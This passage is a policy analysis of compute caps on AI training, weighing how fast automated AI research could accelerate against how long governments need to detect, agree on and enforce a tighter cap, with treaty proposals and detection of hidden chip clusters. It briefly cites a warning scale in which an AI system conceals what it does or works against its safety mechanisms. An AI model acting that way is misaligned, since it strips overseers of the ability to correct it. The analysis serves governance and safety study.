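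Even at ρ = 0, where there is no hard limit, fixed compute weakens the loop. Ho and Whitfill point out that if compute accounts for two-thirds of research input, AI labour works only through the remaining third. This cuts their estimates of r by a factor of three, to between 0.4 and 0.63, so the loop slows down. Davidson and Houlden also assume ρ = 0, but estimate r at 1.2. Much of the difference comes from assumptions about how much smarter researchers contribute, and nobody has measured that contribution.

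### One data set, two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far labour can replace compute in AI research. They collected data on wages, staff numbers, chip prices and compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When chip time gets cheaper relative to staff, firms buy more of it for each employee. The size of this shift gives σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution. Labour and compute replace each other easily if σ is above 1, and there is a bottleneck if it is below 1. A ρ of −1 corresponds to σ = 0.5.

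Their first calculation gave a σ of 2.58. Compute had become far cheaper relative to wages, and the laboratories had bought far more of it per person, as expected if compute could easily replace staff. By this estimate, a shortage of chips would not hold back a large increase in the number of AI researchers.

The second calculation assumes that researchers need trials close to the size of the best current models. These models have grown so fast that the price of each such trial rose faster than wages. Laboratories still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as a firm does with something it can't do without. The resulting estimate of σ was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but not statistically different from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra trials.

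The two calculations give different results because they make different assumptions about whether an idea tested on a small model will also work on a large one, and nobody knows which assumption is right. The first calculation is closer to the truth if small tests can be trusted, and the second is closer if researchers must test near full size.

Both calculations have weaknesses, and both use only 27 data points. If the first were right, adding the size of training runs to it should not have changed the answer, but the answer changed completely. The second relies on the crude assumption that every company in every year spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute. Whitfill and Wu took that ratio from one report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Applying it everywhere holds the number of near-full-size trials constant by assumption, and they concede that the estimate "could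 be badly wrong".

If σ is below 1, Whitfill and Wu think software alone could set off an explosion only if ideas got easier to find as algorithms improved. In that case a fixed staff of human researchers would eventually set one off too, which they find fairly implausible.

### Replies to the bottleneck argument

Tom Davidson's note for Forethought collects the replies. One is that the estimates from other industries come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas automating research with AI would change it by a factor of thousands or millions. Another is that those estimates measure the effect of adding workers but not of having better ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company.

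Better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need, so K does not really stay fixed. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many trials of a given quality. Whitfill and Wu answer that the best models get the same improvement, so a trial near the frontier still takes as large a share of the chips. Davidson replies that algorithmic progress did not slow down over the past decade, even though laboratories could run fewer and fewer near-frontier trials because training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips.

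This is a good reply to the extreme result, where σ is zero and extra staff are useless. It is weaker against a moderate bottleneck, because total compute and the number of researchers both rose during the decade and could have made up for the missing trials. Davidson also argues that the limits implied by the economic estimates are too low, because he finds it implausible that unlimited numbers of superintelligent researchers could speed up AI progress by less than ten times. He grants that someone who believes in the bottleneck could disagree.

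Davidson settles on a ρ between −0.2 and 0, and gives a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute could rise 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. Closing a gap of 100 takes a much smaller increase. In the table, a thousand times today's labour closes it within about five months for every ρ in his range. The bottleneck would protect the example cap for years only if it were close to the strongest case, or if AI couldn't take over enough of the research.

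### Which kind of cap makes the bottleneck bind

Whitfill and Wu's second calculation implies that if experiments are the bottleneck on progress, a treaty capping the size of single training runs would loosen it. In that calculation, progress depends on how many near-full-size trials a developer can run, which is its research compute divided by the size of its largest training run. A cap stops the largest run from growing but lets research compute keep growing. Each new data centre then allows more near-full-size trials, which has not happened for the past decade.

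Suppose a cap limits each run to 10²⁸ FLOP, and a useful trial takes 1% of that, or 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer with a million H100 chips could run about 300 trials in a year if it used them for nothing else. With two million chips it could run about 600 without breaking the cap.

If the ceiling instead covered all the compute a developer owns, and were set at the 10²⁰ FLOP/s that some regulatory proposals mention, the same developer could run about 30 trials a year. The AI researchers would need chips from the same supply, so running more copies of them would mean fewer trials. If ρ is well below 0, progress would soon level off at a few times its present pace. If labour replaces compute as easily as the first calculation suggests, progress could keep speeding up under the ceiling, because better algorithms would let the same chips run more researchers. Even then, the developer couldn't add researchers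 by buying more chips.

The bottleneck argument is therefore a reason for a superintelligence cap to limit total compute as well as single runs, and it gives little reassurance that limiting single runs alone would be enough. To spare everyday uses of AI, the treaty could count only chips used for research, but inspectors might struggle to tell these from chips used for other purposes.

### Why the experts disagree

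In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, brought together people from AI companies, government and universities to discuss automated AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants with strong views fell into two camps, one expecting rapid progress to very advanced systems and the other an early plateau. The two camps often talked past each other because they had different ideas of how research works.

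In the most dramatic scenario, AI takes over more and more tasks, and research goes ten, then a hundred, then a thousand times as fast. A "fizzle" starts the same way, but each gain leads to too little further progress, and capabilities level off. In a third scenario, AI never masters some tasks, so the people doing them limit how fast research can go. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a process that isn't sped up limits the speed of the whole. In the fourth, the "expanding pie", progress may be very fast, but it keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

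Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the matter in advance, because each camp can explain away evidence for the other. When AI systems struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, for example, a sceptic saw a sign of limited general intelligence, while an optimist saw poor software that somebody would soon fix. The figures from 2026 can also be read both ways. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of research and development work at Anthropic that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. Somebody expecting an explosion would expect the rise to continue, while somebody expecting a plateau would say that the first 26% was the easy part, which the figures don't rule out.

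Researchers also disagree about what a runaway would produce. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, such as optimising AI code, from broad ones that matter in the rest of the economy. A loop might quickly improve the narrow kind and give a laboratory a superhuman AI engineer that was still a mediocre biologist. That would not yet be a superintelligence, so governments would have more time. Some of the workshop's participants thought AI that excels at AI research would pick up other fields easily, while others thought it would need costly data or slow trial and error in each one. The first group may well be right if the AI engineer finds ways to learn from fewer examples, which is one of the things it would be working on.

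### Evidence that could separate the views

Ho and Whitfill want experiments. A company could give similar teams of researchers different amounts of compute, chosen at random, and measure how much less the teams with fewer chips discover. It could also test how often an idea that works in a small training run still works in a large one. The second test directly addresses the question that divides Whitfill and Wu's two results. But only a handful of companies have enough chips to run it at full scale, and they have a commercial reason not to publish the results.

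Data from companies would also help. Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, what share of their technical advances AI produces, and how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI models. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose that companies report confidentially to governments how they split their compute and what share of their research spending goes on capital instead of staff.

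The split of a company's compute between experiments and AI researchers would be especially useful evidence. As AI labour gets cheaper, the company should move chips from experiments to AI researchers if that labour can replace experiments. Otherwise, it will soon have more ideas than it can test, and experiments should take a growing share. Inspectors who were already counting chips for a treaty could ask for this figure without seeing any algorithms.

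Evidence about the hardest tasks will probably come last. Toner and colleagues describe AI research as a ladder that goes from engineering to running experiments, then having ideas, and finally setting a direction. They knew of no benchmark for the top two rungs, and they warn that there may be little sign of progress on them until shortly before full automation. They suggest watching how long AI takes to get from each of the lower rungs to the next.

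### The 2025 forecasts, a year later

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (August 2025), a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, collected estimates of the chance of a threefold acceleration before 2029 from eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on general questions. A threefold acceleration meant that, in some two-year period, effective compute would grow by at least as much as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. If it grew tenfold a year over those six years, it would have to grow a millionfold in two.

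The median specialist gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. The specialists' median rose only to 20.5% when they were asked to suppose that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, but the superforecasters' rose to 18%. The specialists thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. These medians are fragile because there were only eighteen participants, and some of their estimates differed by several orders of magnitude.

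METR's later measurements, 1.9 for Anthropic and 1.4 for the whole industry, are well below threefold. If Anthropic's figure stayed at 1.9 for the year to October 2026, it would have to average 4.1 over the following year to average threefold across the two years. The comparison is loose because METR tracked an index of test scores, not effective compute, and the forecast was about the field as a whole. Even so, the superforecasters' 8% now looks too low. The specialists' 20% is easier to defend, since the industry figure has risen only a fifth of the way from 1 to 3.

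The forecast's deadline makes it less useful for judging a cap. Chan, Winter and colleagues extend recent trends and tentatively expect AI to complete research projects lasting several months by mid-2028. An acceleration that began then could not span a full two years before 2029, so the forecasters who doubted it would happen by the deadline could be right even if it happens by 2030.

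## Comparing the time left with the time needed to react

The last premise of the objection is that governments react more slowly than capped developers improve their models. The cap comes too late if the time left is shorter than the reaction time. In the running example, a developer at the ceiling needs a hundredfold gain in algorithmic efficiency, which would take 53 months at the old pace. If the warning comes at the start, the time left is 53 months divided by the average speed-up factor. The reaction time is harder to estimate because no government has had to tighten a cap on AI. The events of 2026 at least give a duration for each of its four parts: noticing, confirming, agreeing and enforcing.

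### Sixteen months from warning to summit

In the best-documented case so far, it took about four weeks to notice that models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's warning threshold. METR dates those models to 15 July 2026, and its staff arrived on 12 August. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low. Four weeks may be an underestimate, because the models could have crossed the threshold before July and METR was there only because Anthropic had invited it.

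Confirmation took another twelve weeks, eleven at the company and one to publish, and the result still ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Relying on the company's own word would have been quicker but risky. In May, METR concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion.

The US government has allowed itself less time. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), an executive order of 2 June asks companies to submit their models voluntarily for 30 days of safety testing before general release. The period was reportedly 90 days until companies lobbied against it. Ninety days would just have covered a check like METR's, which took 85. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) objects even to the shorter review, because it gives government security agencies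 a say over information technology before the public sees it. This worry is reasonable, and it makes longer reviews hard to adopt.

Reaching agreement is the slowest part of reacting. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI could outpace people's ability to control it, citing the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests AI models, which called itself highly uncertain. He wants the G20 countries to agree a compact in 2027, under Britain's presidency. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the leaders' summit is not until November that year, and that Burnham conceded the world couldn't wait until then. The compact would not tighten a cap, because the four guardrails in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) cover human control,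 openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit, and none of them limits training compute or automated AI research.

A year may be optimistic. *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, describes Washington alone as years away from consensus on the risks of advanced AI. Arms control offers both a slow and a fast precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union opened talks on START, their treaty to cut long-range nuclear weapons, in 1982 and signed it in 1991. New START, which built on the earlier treaty's inspections, took about a year, from 2009 to 2010. New START is the better guide to tightening a cap that already exists.

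A single government can enforce a decision in days if the company is on its own soil. Reuters' *Anthropic becomes a cautionary sovereign-AI fable* reports that the White House placed severe export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, over concerns that users could bypass Fable's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic responded by suspending access altogether. But export controls restrict who else may use a model, and the objection to the cap is about what a company does with a model in its own laboratory.

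| Step | Case | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Anthropic's July models to the start of METR's work | 4 weeks |
| Confirming | Start of METR's work to publication | 12 weeks |
| Agreeing | Burnham's warning to the G20 leaders' summit | 12 months |
| Enforcing | US export controls on Mythos and Fable | days |

The summit is 16 months after 15 July 2026. A cap could take effect by then only if the leaders agree at the first attempt and every country enforces the agreement at once.

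### The break-even speed-up

The cap fails when the average speed-up factor exceeds a break-even value:

break-even speed-up = 53 ÷ (reaction time + months before anyone notices the warning)

The break-even value is about 4.4 if the warning is noticed at once and reacting takes 12 months. The table also shows the effect of noticing the warning a year late.

| Reaction time | Break-even, warning noticed at once | Break-even, warning noticed a year late |
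|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 8.8 | 2.9 |
| 12 months | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| 24 months | 2.2 | 1.5 |

A year's delay most hurts the government that reacts fastest, shrinking its margin by two thirds. For a reaction time of 16 months, the break-even pace is 3.3. METR estimates the current pace at 1.9 for Anthropic and 1.4 for the industry, which would leave 28 and 38 months respectively. So if the warning came today and the pace stayed the same, governments could tighten the cap with about a year to spare. The final training run would add perhaps three months.

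That margin depends on the 53-month figure. Epoch AI's Anson Ho now guesses that algorithms improve tenfold a year. If so, a hundredfold gain takes 24 months at the old pace, and the break-even value for a 16-month reaction falls to 1.5, which Anthropic has already passed.

The pace is also likely to increase. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports AISI's earlier finding that the length of the hacking and security tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February the doubling time was under five months, and the strongest models since then have improved even faster. The doubling rate has therefore risen by a factor of at least 1.6, though it measures task length rather than algorithmic efficiency.

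If each gain in efficiency speeds up the next, the margin disappears. Suppose research starts at twice the old pace and each doubling of efficiency takes 82% as long as the one before, as it does when r is 1.4. The hundredfold gain then takes about 16 months, the same as the reaction time in the example. Mowshowitz, who is more alarmed, says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The extrapolation is naive because the trend has only about a year of data behind it, but governments would be planning with the same data.

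### Why the warning may come late

An average can hide a sudden change. Suppose the speed-up factor stays at 2 for 18 months, then jumps to 10 because AI has taken over the last tasks that only people could do. The first 18 months bring 36 months' worth of progress at the old pace, and the remaining 17 months' worth takes 1.7 months. The factor averages only 2.7 over the whole period. A government that needs 12 months to react would have enough time if it started on the first day, but less than two months if it waited for the jump.

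Outsiders would probably hear about such a jump late, because companies use their strongest models in-house before releasing them. A test 30 days before release comes at the end of this private period, but a model that speeds up AI research does so from the first day its developer uses it. Companies also decide who gets access to their models. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic withheld its latest model from AISI.

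Existing tests are becoming too easy to measure further progress. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score near the top of it, and a better model then gets much the same score. A forum user, wunan, in *wunan's shortform*, quoted a complaint that Anthropic had described all its tests of AI research ability as close to saturation and had given very little evidence against an imminent, dramatic acceleration. METR's time-horizon tests were near their limit with Mythos Preview. Harder tests would help, but tasks that take a person several weeks are slow to write and check.

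The more serious problem is that a warning clear enough to move governments is likely to come late. The Institute for Security and Technology's *An AI Loss of Control “Warning Shot”* ranks warnings by severity. At its third level, people can still intervene and correct course, but that ability may start to break down at the fourth, where a system may be concealing what it does or working against its safety mechanisms. Chatham House (2026), in a March paper on AI governance, calls coordination close to impossible under present politics and advises states to prepare for action after a crisis. If that is right, governments would agree faster after a crisis, but much of the time left would be gone by then. A superintelligence cap would have its best chance if a third-level incident frightened governments as much as a fourth-level one would.

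### Options that governments cannot get back

*The Closing Window*, Barnett's August 2026 paper, examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. It lists fifteen developments and rates how hard each would be to undo. Five are rated almost impossible to reverse, including continued algorithmic progress and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model.

Several others of the fifteen, besides better algorithms and longer reasoning, shorten the time left in the running example. Distributed training lets a developer spread a large run across many sites, using clusters that each look harmless. As AI chips spread to more owners and countries, inspectors miss more of them, even if most chips stay in a few large data centres.

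Barnett's broad definition of a dangerous model matters most for a superintelligence cap. It includes any system that could substantially help to build a more dangerous one. A permitted system that could automate AI research would count as dangerous, so on this view the deadline is the arrival of that system, which comes before superintelligence. Suppose such a system becomes possible at the ceiling after only a tenfold gain in efficiency. At the old pace, that would leave 27 months, and the break-even speed-up for a 12-month reaction would fall from 4.4 to 2.2.

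The earlier deadline makes sense because governments can't easily take a model back. Barnett writes that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The largest open models are about one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Training leaves copies on many machines, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that all of them have been deleted. Lowering the ceiling could stop the next large training run, but the automated researchers would still exist and could keep improving algorithms without it.

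Barnett also thinks that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, because benchmarks miss important abilities and nobody knows what a model will be able to do until it exists. He concludes that governments should act early. Taken alone, this argument could justify acting at any level of capability, since a threshold nobody can identify could lie below today's models as easily as above them. His practical advice is easier to accept. He asks governments to track chips, require developers to report capabilities and incidents, protect whistleblowers and consider resident inspectors. These measures would shorten the noticing and confirming stages without halting AI development.

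### A clock inside the agreement

Even after countries reach an agreement, the time left can be shorter than the time needed to react. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026), the economist Gan modelled two rival countries that agree to pause AI development and asked how long each would have to respond if the other secretly resumed.

The model follows a capability index, F, from 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field:

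dF/dt = φ(F) × (x × K)^0.5

K is a country's total compute and x is the share it spends on capability research. Because of the exponent, quadrupling the compute only doubles the pace. AI's help with the research, φ(F), makes it ten times as fast at the end as at the start. At full speed the takeoff lasts 18 months, a figure Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. F takes about 15 of those months to reach the halfway point, so a government that waited until then would have about three months left.

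The follower starts six months behind the leader. It advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, which closes about a tenth of the gap each month. If it cheats on the first day of the pause, it catches up in 12 months. But both countries double their compute every six months during the pause, so a follower that starts cheating later needs less time to catch up. After a year of compliance it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. An inspector comparing the two countries' best models would see the same gap throughout.

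Gan then asks whether inspections can deter cheating at a price both countries would accept. If inspectors would uncover a violation at an average rate of m per month, the chance of catching a cheat within w months is:

1 − e^(−m × w)

A shorter window therefore requires more inspection. In the example, deterrence requires m to be at least 0.383/w, where 0.383 measures the temptation to cheat. Neither country will accept an m above 0.056, because the inspections would then cost more than it gains from cooperation. Both conditions can hold only if w is at least 6.9 months, and the follower's catch-up time falls below that at month 18.9 of the pause.

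| Change to the example | Last month in which both countries would cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Two months needed to restart research after catching a cheat | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | never |

In the basic example, inspectors who were still setting up their equipment at month 19 would therefore be too late. In one variation, Gan uses the high risk of catastrophe that the takeoff model implies. Neither threats nor inspections can deter cheating at first, because the leader would rather stay paused than rejoin such a dangerous race. Safety research makes the threat to restart believable after 6.1 months, and cooperation then lasts only until month 10.4.

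These dates are not forecasts. Gan says no evidence guides the values the two countries place on survival and control, and the follower's lag and catch-up time are also judgements, made by the AI Futures Project. The window shrinks as compute grows in every variation that has a window, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the dates. Gan's standard for deterrence is also lenient, since a country that cheated under the minimum level of inspection would still get away with it 68% of the time. Cutting that to 5% at the start of the pause would take an m of 0.25, about four and a half times what either country would accept in the example. A government that expected cheating to end in superintelligence might well accept more.

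In Gan's scenario, countries freeze capability research completely. A superintelligence cap would let them continue it below the cap, so a cheater would have better algorithms as well as more chips, and the window for reacting would presumably close faster. The growth in chips is another reason to limit total compute as well as single training runs.

### The case that governments would see it coming

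Defenders of the cap can point out that AI progress has so far been gradual and fairly public. AISI has tested leading models since November 2023 and published the trends in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Outsiders can also track revenue. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold early in 2026. Part of that acceleration occurred because Anthropic, which has grown faster than OpenAI, now makes up more of the total. Revenue also comes from released products, so it would reflect a jump inside a laboratory only after the company started selling the result.

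The current pace may not last, either. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts growth in the length of tasks AI can complete at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, because reinforcement learning, which produced much of the gain, would by then use a sizable share of compute and could no longer grow so easily. The reasoning is sound, but neither METR's October data nor AISI's latest tests show the slowdown yet.

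The best argument for the cap is that a treaty could cut the reaction time. Most of the 16 months was spent reaching agreement, and governments can do much of that in advance. Gan cites an American assessment of START based on whether the United States could collect the information, judge whether cheating mattered and respond in time, with no separate step for negotiating a response. A superintelligence cap could work the same way, with inspectors already inside the laboratories and a lower ceiling that takes effect as soon as they confirm a specified speed-up. If this cut the reaction time to six months, the cap would hold up to an average factor of 8.8. That is slightly above 8, the median jump that Davidson and Houlden expect when AI takes over all the research. At tenfold algorithmic progress a year, however, a factor of 8 would leave only three months.

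An automatic response would also sometimes follow a false alarm. METR's careful estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic ranged from 1.3 to 3, so a trigger set at 2 could easily make a company lose months of work over an acceleration that never happened. Governments would have to accept that risk before they knew whose companies would lose the time, and the American review period shrank from 90 days to 30 even though it was voluntary.

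## Choosing a lower cap

Governments that can't count on reacting within a year or so could set a lower cap, which would leave a wider gap between the most capable AI system allowed and superintelligence. The most detailed plan of this kind is the agreement that Scher and colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the cap in the running example. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, keeps the same numbers.

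### Why 10²⁴, 10²³ and 10²²

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do than how much compute goes into it, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it exists. Developers use "scaling laws" to estimate from small models how well a larger one will predict text. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that these laws aren't enough to predict a model's abilities, partly because nobody knows how skill at predicting text translates into skill at AI research, and partly because the laws hold only while algorithms and data stay the same.

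The ban at 10²⁴ FLOP is therefore a guess. MIRI calls it a gamble that nobody could train a superintelligence with that much compute and the algorithms that exist when the agreement starts. The limit is a third of the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and the margin is partly meant to absorb algorithmic progress. MIRI expected the agreement to start one or two years after publication. Algorithms improve about threefold a year, so the same compute would by then be three to nine times as effective. One of those years has passed and the limit hasn't changed, so part of the margin is already gone.

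MIRI compares the choice to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, when the right response is to brake hard. The comparison is persuasive if the cliff is near or if braking loses little. But MIRI grants that a cap set too low would waste a huge amount of value, and the comparison doesn't show how much value to give up.

The limit of 10²³ FLOP is for models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and published the weights (the billions of numbers that make up a finished model) of many of them. Governments can't stop people from using the published models, but they can stop anyone from modifying them heavily. The agreement therefore counts any further training of an older model as post-training and bans post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP.

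Runs above 10²² FLOP need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, and developers may use only techniques on an approved list. Sixteen H100 chips take about a week to do 10²² FLOP, so hobbyists won't exceed this threshold by accident, and models of this size have so far seemed harmless. Officials can also test the models trained in this band to see how much capability a given amount of compute now produces, and adjust the limits.

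These numbers depend on a rule that anyone with more than 16 H100 chips (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) must keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen chips would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a small private cluster could break the ban only very slowly. But MIRI admits that inspectors probably can't reliably find clusters just above 16 chips.

### Who may change the numbers

Under the agreement, a technical body proposes new limits, and an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, can veto them. If waiting would be dangerous, the head of the technical body can change a limit immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, left the decision to a majority of a 15-member council.

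Scher and colleagues favor the veto because it makes the limits harder to relax under short-term pressure, but it also makes them harder to tighten. A fixed limit gets looser every year as algorithms improve, and one government can keep it fixed by not agreeing to a change. The majority vote was better in this respect, though neither Washington nor Beijing would be likely to accept being outvoted.

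Miotti of ControlAI proposed similar numbers two years earlier. In *Taking control* (2023), he recommended a ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly the size of ChatGPT at the time, and argued that the vast majority of AI development needs far less. His draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), adds regulation from 10²¹ FLOP up. The parties would meet at least once a year to review the limits, which Miotti expected to fall.

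The limits in Miotti's own proposals have since gone up. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the limits in the four international proposals that give numbers, including a 2025 plan by Miotti and others. The table adds Miotti's 2023 draft.

| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licensing or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 draft treaty | 10²⁴ | 10²¹ |
| Miotti and others, 2025 | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ |
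| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | none given |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 10²² |

The cap in Miotti's proposed ban rose a thousandfold in two years. Leading models grew much larger over that period, and a ban that would have covered a handful of systems in 2023 would have covered dozens by 2025. If campaigners keep raising the cap to stay above the best current models, a low cap becomes less likely every year.

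### What six orders of magnitude buy

In the running example, developers under a cap of 10²⁴ need a millionfold gain in efficiency to reach superintelligence, instead of a hundredfold gain. The table applies the earlier formula to lower caps.

| Cap | Gap | Months at the old pace | Months at a speed-up of 2 | Months at a speed-up of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 100 | 53 | 27 | 5 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,000 | 80 | 40 | 8 |
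| 10²⁵ FLOP | 100,000 | 133 | 66 | 13 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,000,000 | 160 | 80 | 16 |

If governments need 16 months to react, the lowest cap holds up to an average speed-up of 10, while the cap of 10²⁸ fails at 3.3. This advantage shrinks if algorithms improve faster than the eight-month estimate. At Ho's best guess of tenfold a year, a millionfold gain takes six years without any speed-up, so the lowest cap holds only up to an average speed-up of 4.5.

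A low cap might also keep the speed-up factor down. Under a cap of 10²⁸, developers could train a model ten times the size of today's best and set it to work on AI research. Under a cap of 10²⁴, new models would for some time be worse than existing ones, so the best models available for AI research would be today's. That makes the column for a speed-up of 2 more plausible than the column for 10. This may be the strongest argument for a low cap, because it would weaken the feedback loop as well as widen the gap.

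A low cap does much less to stop people from finding better algorithms, because every innovation in Barnett's study would have fitted under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

Hidden chips also shorten the 160 months. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can usually find a site with 10,000 H100s, because it draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusual on such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips uses the same kind of cooling units as hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container. One program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four below that size.

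A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could do about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. In the example, that is far too little for superintelligence today, but it becomes enough once algorithms are about 3,200 times as efficient, which takes 93 months at the old pace and 46 at twice that pace. After that, the low cap still limits developers who obey it, but a cheat could build superintelligence first at a site close to the smallest size satellites can detect. Tracking every chip from the factory would help, since a hidden site would then have to use chips that had gone missing before the treaty.

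### The models that already exist

Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of warships, as a precedent for limits below the current maximum. But a model can't be scrapped once people have copied it. A cap on training limits which models people may build next, but the objection to the superintelligence cap is about what companies do with the models they already have.

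Scher and colleagues would let people keep using every model from before the agreement, whatever its size. Monitored data centres could run them, while inspectors made sure that nobody was training a new one. One way to prevent training is to connect the chips with slow cables. Training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so a data centre with slow connections could answer customers' questions but couldn't train a large model.

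Unfortunately, an automated AI researcher is a finished model being run, so slow cables wouldn't stop it from reading papers, writing code or designing experiments. Many experiments are also small enough to be legal without approval. By Barnett's count, the original Transformer took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, 1/250 of the level at which monitoring starts. The compute limits therefore don't rule out recursive self-improvement, and Scher and colleagues rely on a separate ban on certain kinds of research to prevent it.

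They anticipated this problem, writing that if developers had already trained a system that could do much of the work of AI development, governments would need to control the use of models as well as their training. Their agreement has no controls on use, which would be more invasive and much harder to verify. They thought it could do without them because, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable of advancing the creation of superintelligence by much.

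That judgement looks worse now. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, and the agreement would let Anthropic keep those models. In July 2026, according to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. They said that their companies were close to automating it fully. They could be wrong, but they know the systems. When Scher and colleagues published the agreement in conference proceedings that same month, they still described it as technically sufficient if governments implemented it today. That may be true of the whole agreement, including its research ban, but it is hard to believe that the compute limits alone would be enough.

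The limit on post-training helps, since 10²³ FLOP is about a ten-thousandth of the compute that probably went into Mythos Preview. But it applies to each run, not to a model's total. A developer could ask to post-train an old model repeatedly at 9 × 10²² FLOP per run, and only an alert inspector would stop it. Runs below 10²² FLOP wouldn't need permission. Adding up all of a model's training, as Aguirre proposes, would close this gap. Better prompts and tools can also improve an old model without training, and the technical body could do little more than watch for this.

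Public weights are less worrying than they seem. The largest cluster that escapes monitoring, sixteen H100s, has 1,280 gigabytes of memory, which is just enough to run one of the largest open models, since these take up about a terabyte. A group with that cluster could run a few automated researchers, while a leading company could run an enormous number.

Old models also make it easier to train new ones through distillation, so MIRI's estimate of catch-up progress applies here. If the compute needed to match a given model falls 16-fold a year, a legal 10²⁴ FLOP model could match one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP after two and a half years. At 60-fold a year, it could do so after 20 months. A commenter under MIRI's post thought the method unreliable but still forecast a similar 13-fold fall in the year to September 2026. At that rate, matching DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP,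 would take about 3 × 10²³ a year later, well under the cap. The agreement's list of approved techniques is meant to prevent this, but it would have to work very well.

Miotti's 2023 draft handles old models more simply, by banning the possession and use of any system above 10²⁴ FLOP as well as its development. This would have been drastic but conceivable in 2023, when few such systems existed. Today it would mean switching off nearly every leading chatbot and asking people all over the world to delete their copies of open models. Governments could shut down the chatbots if they were frightened enough, but they have no way to check that people have deleted their copies.

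### What a lower cap costs

The most obvious drawback of a lower cap is that people would not get better AI. Hospitals and offices would keep the models they use now, but next year's improved versions would be illegal. Scher and colleagues would let self-driving cars, medical technology and safety tests exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision. These exceptions would reduce the loss but not remove it, because many of the gains in coding, translation and teaching have come from larger general models, which the ban targets.

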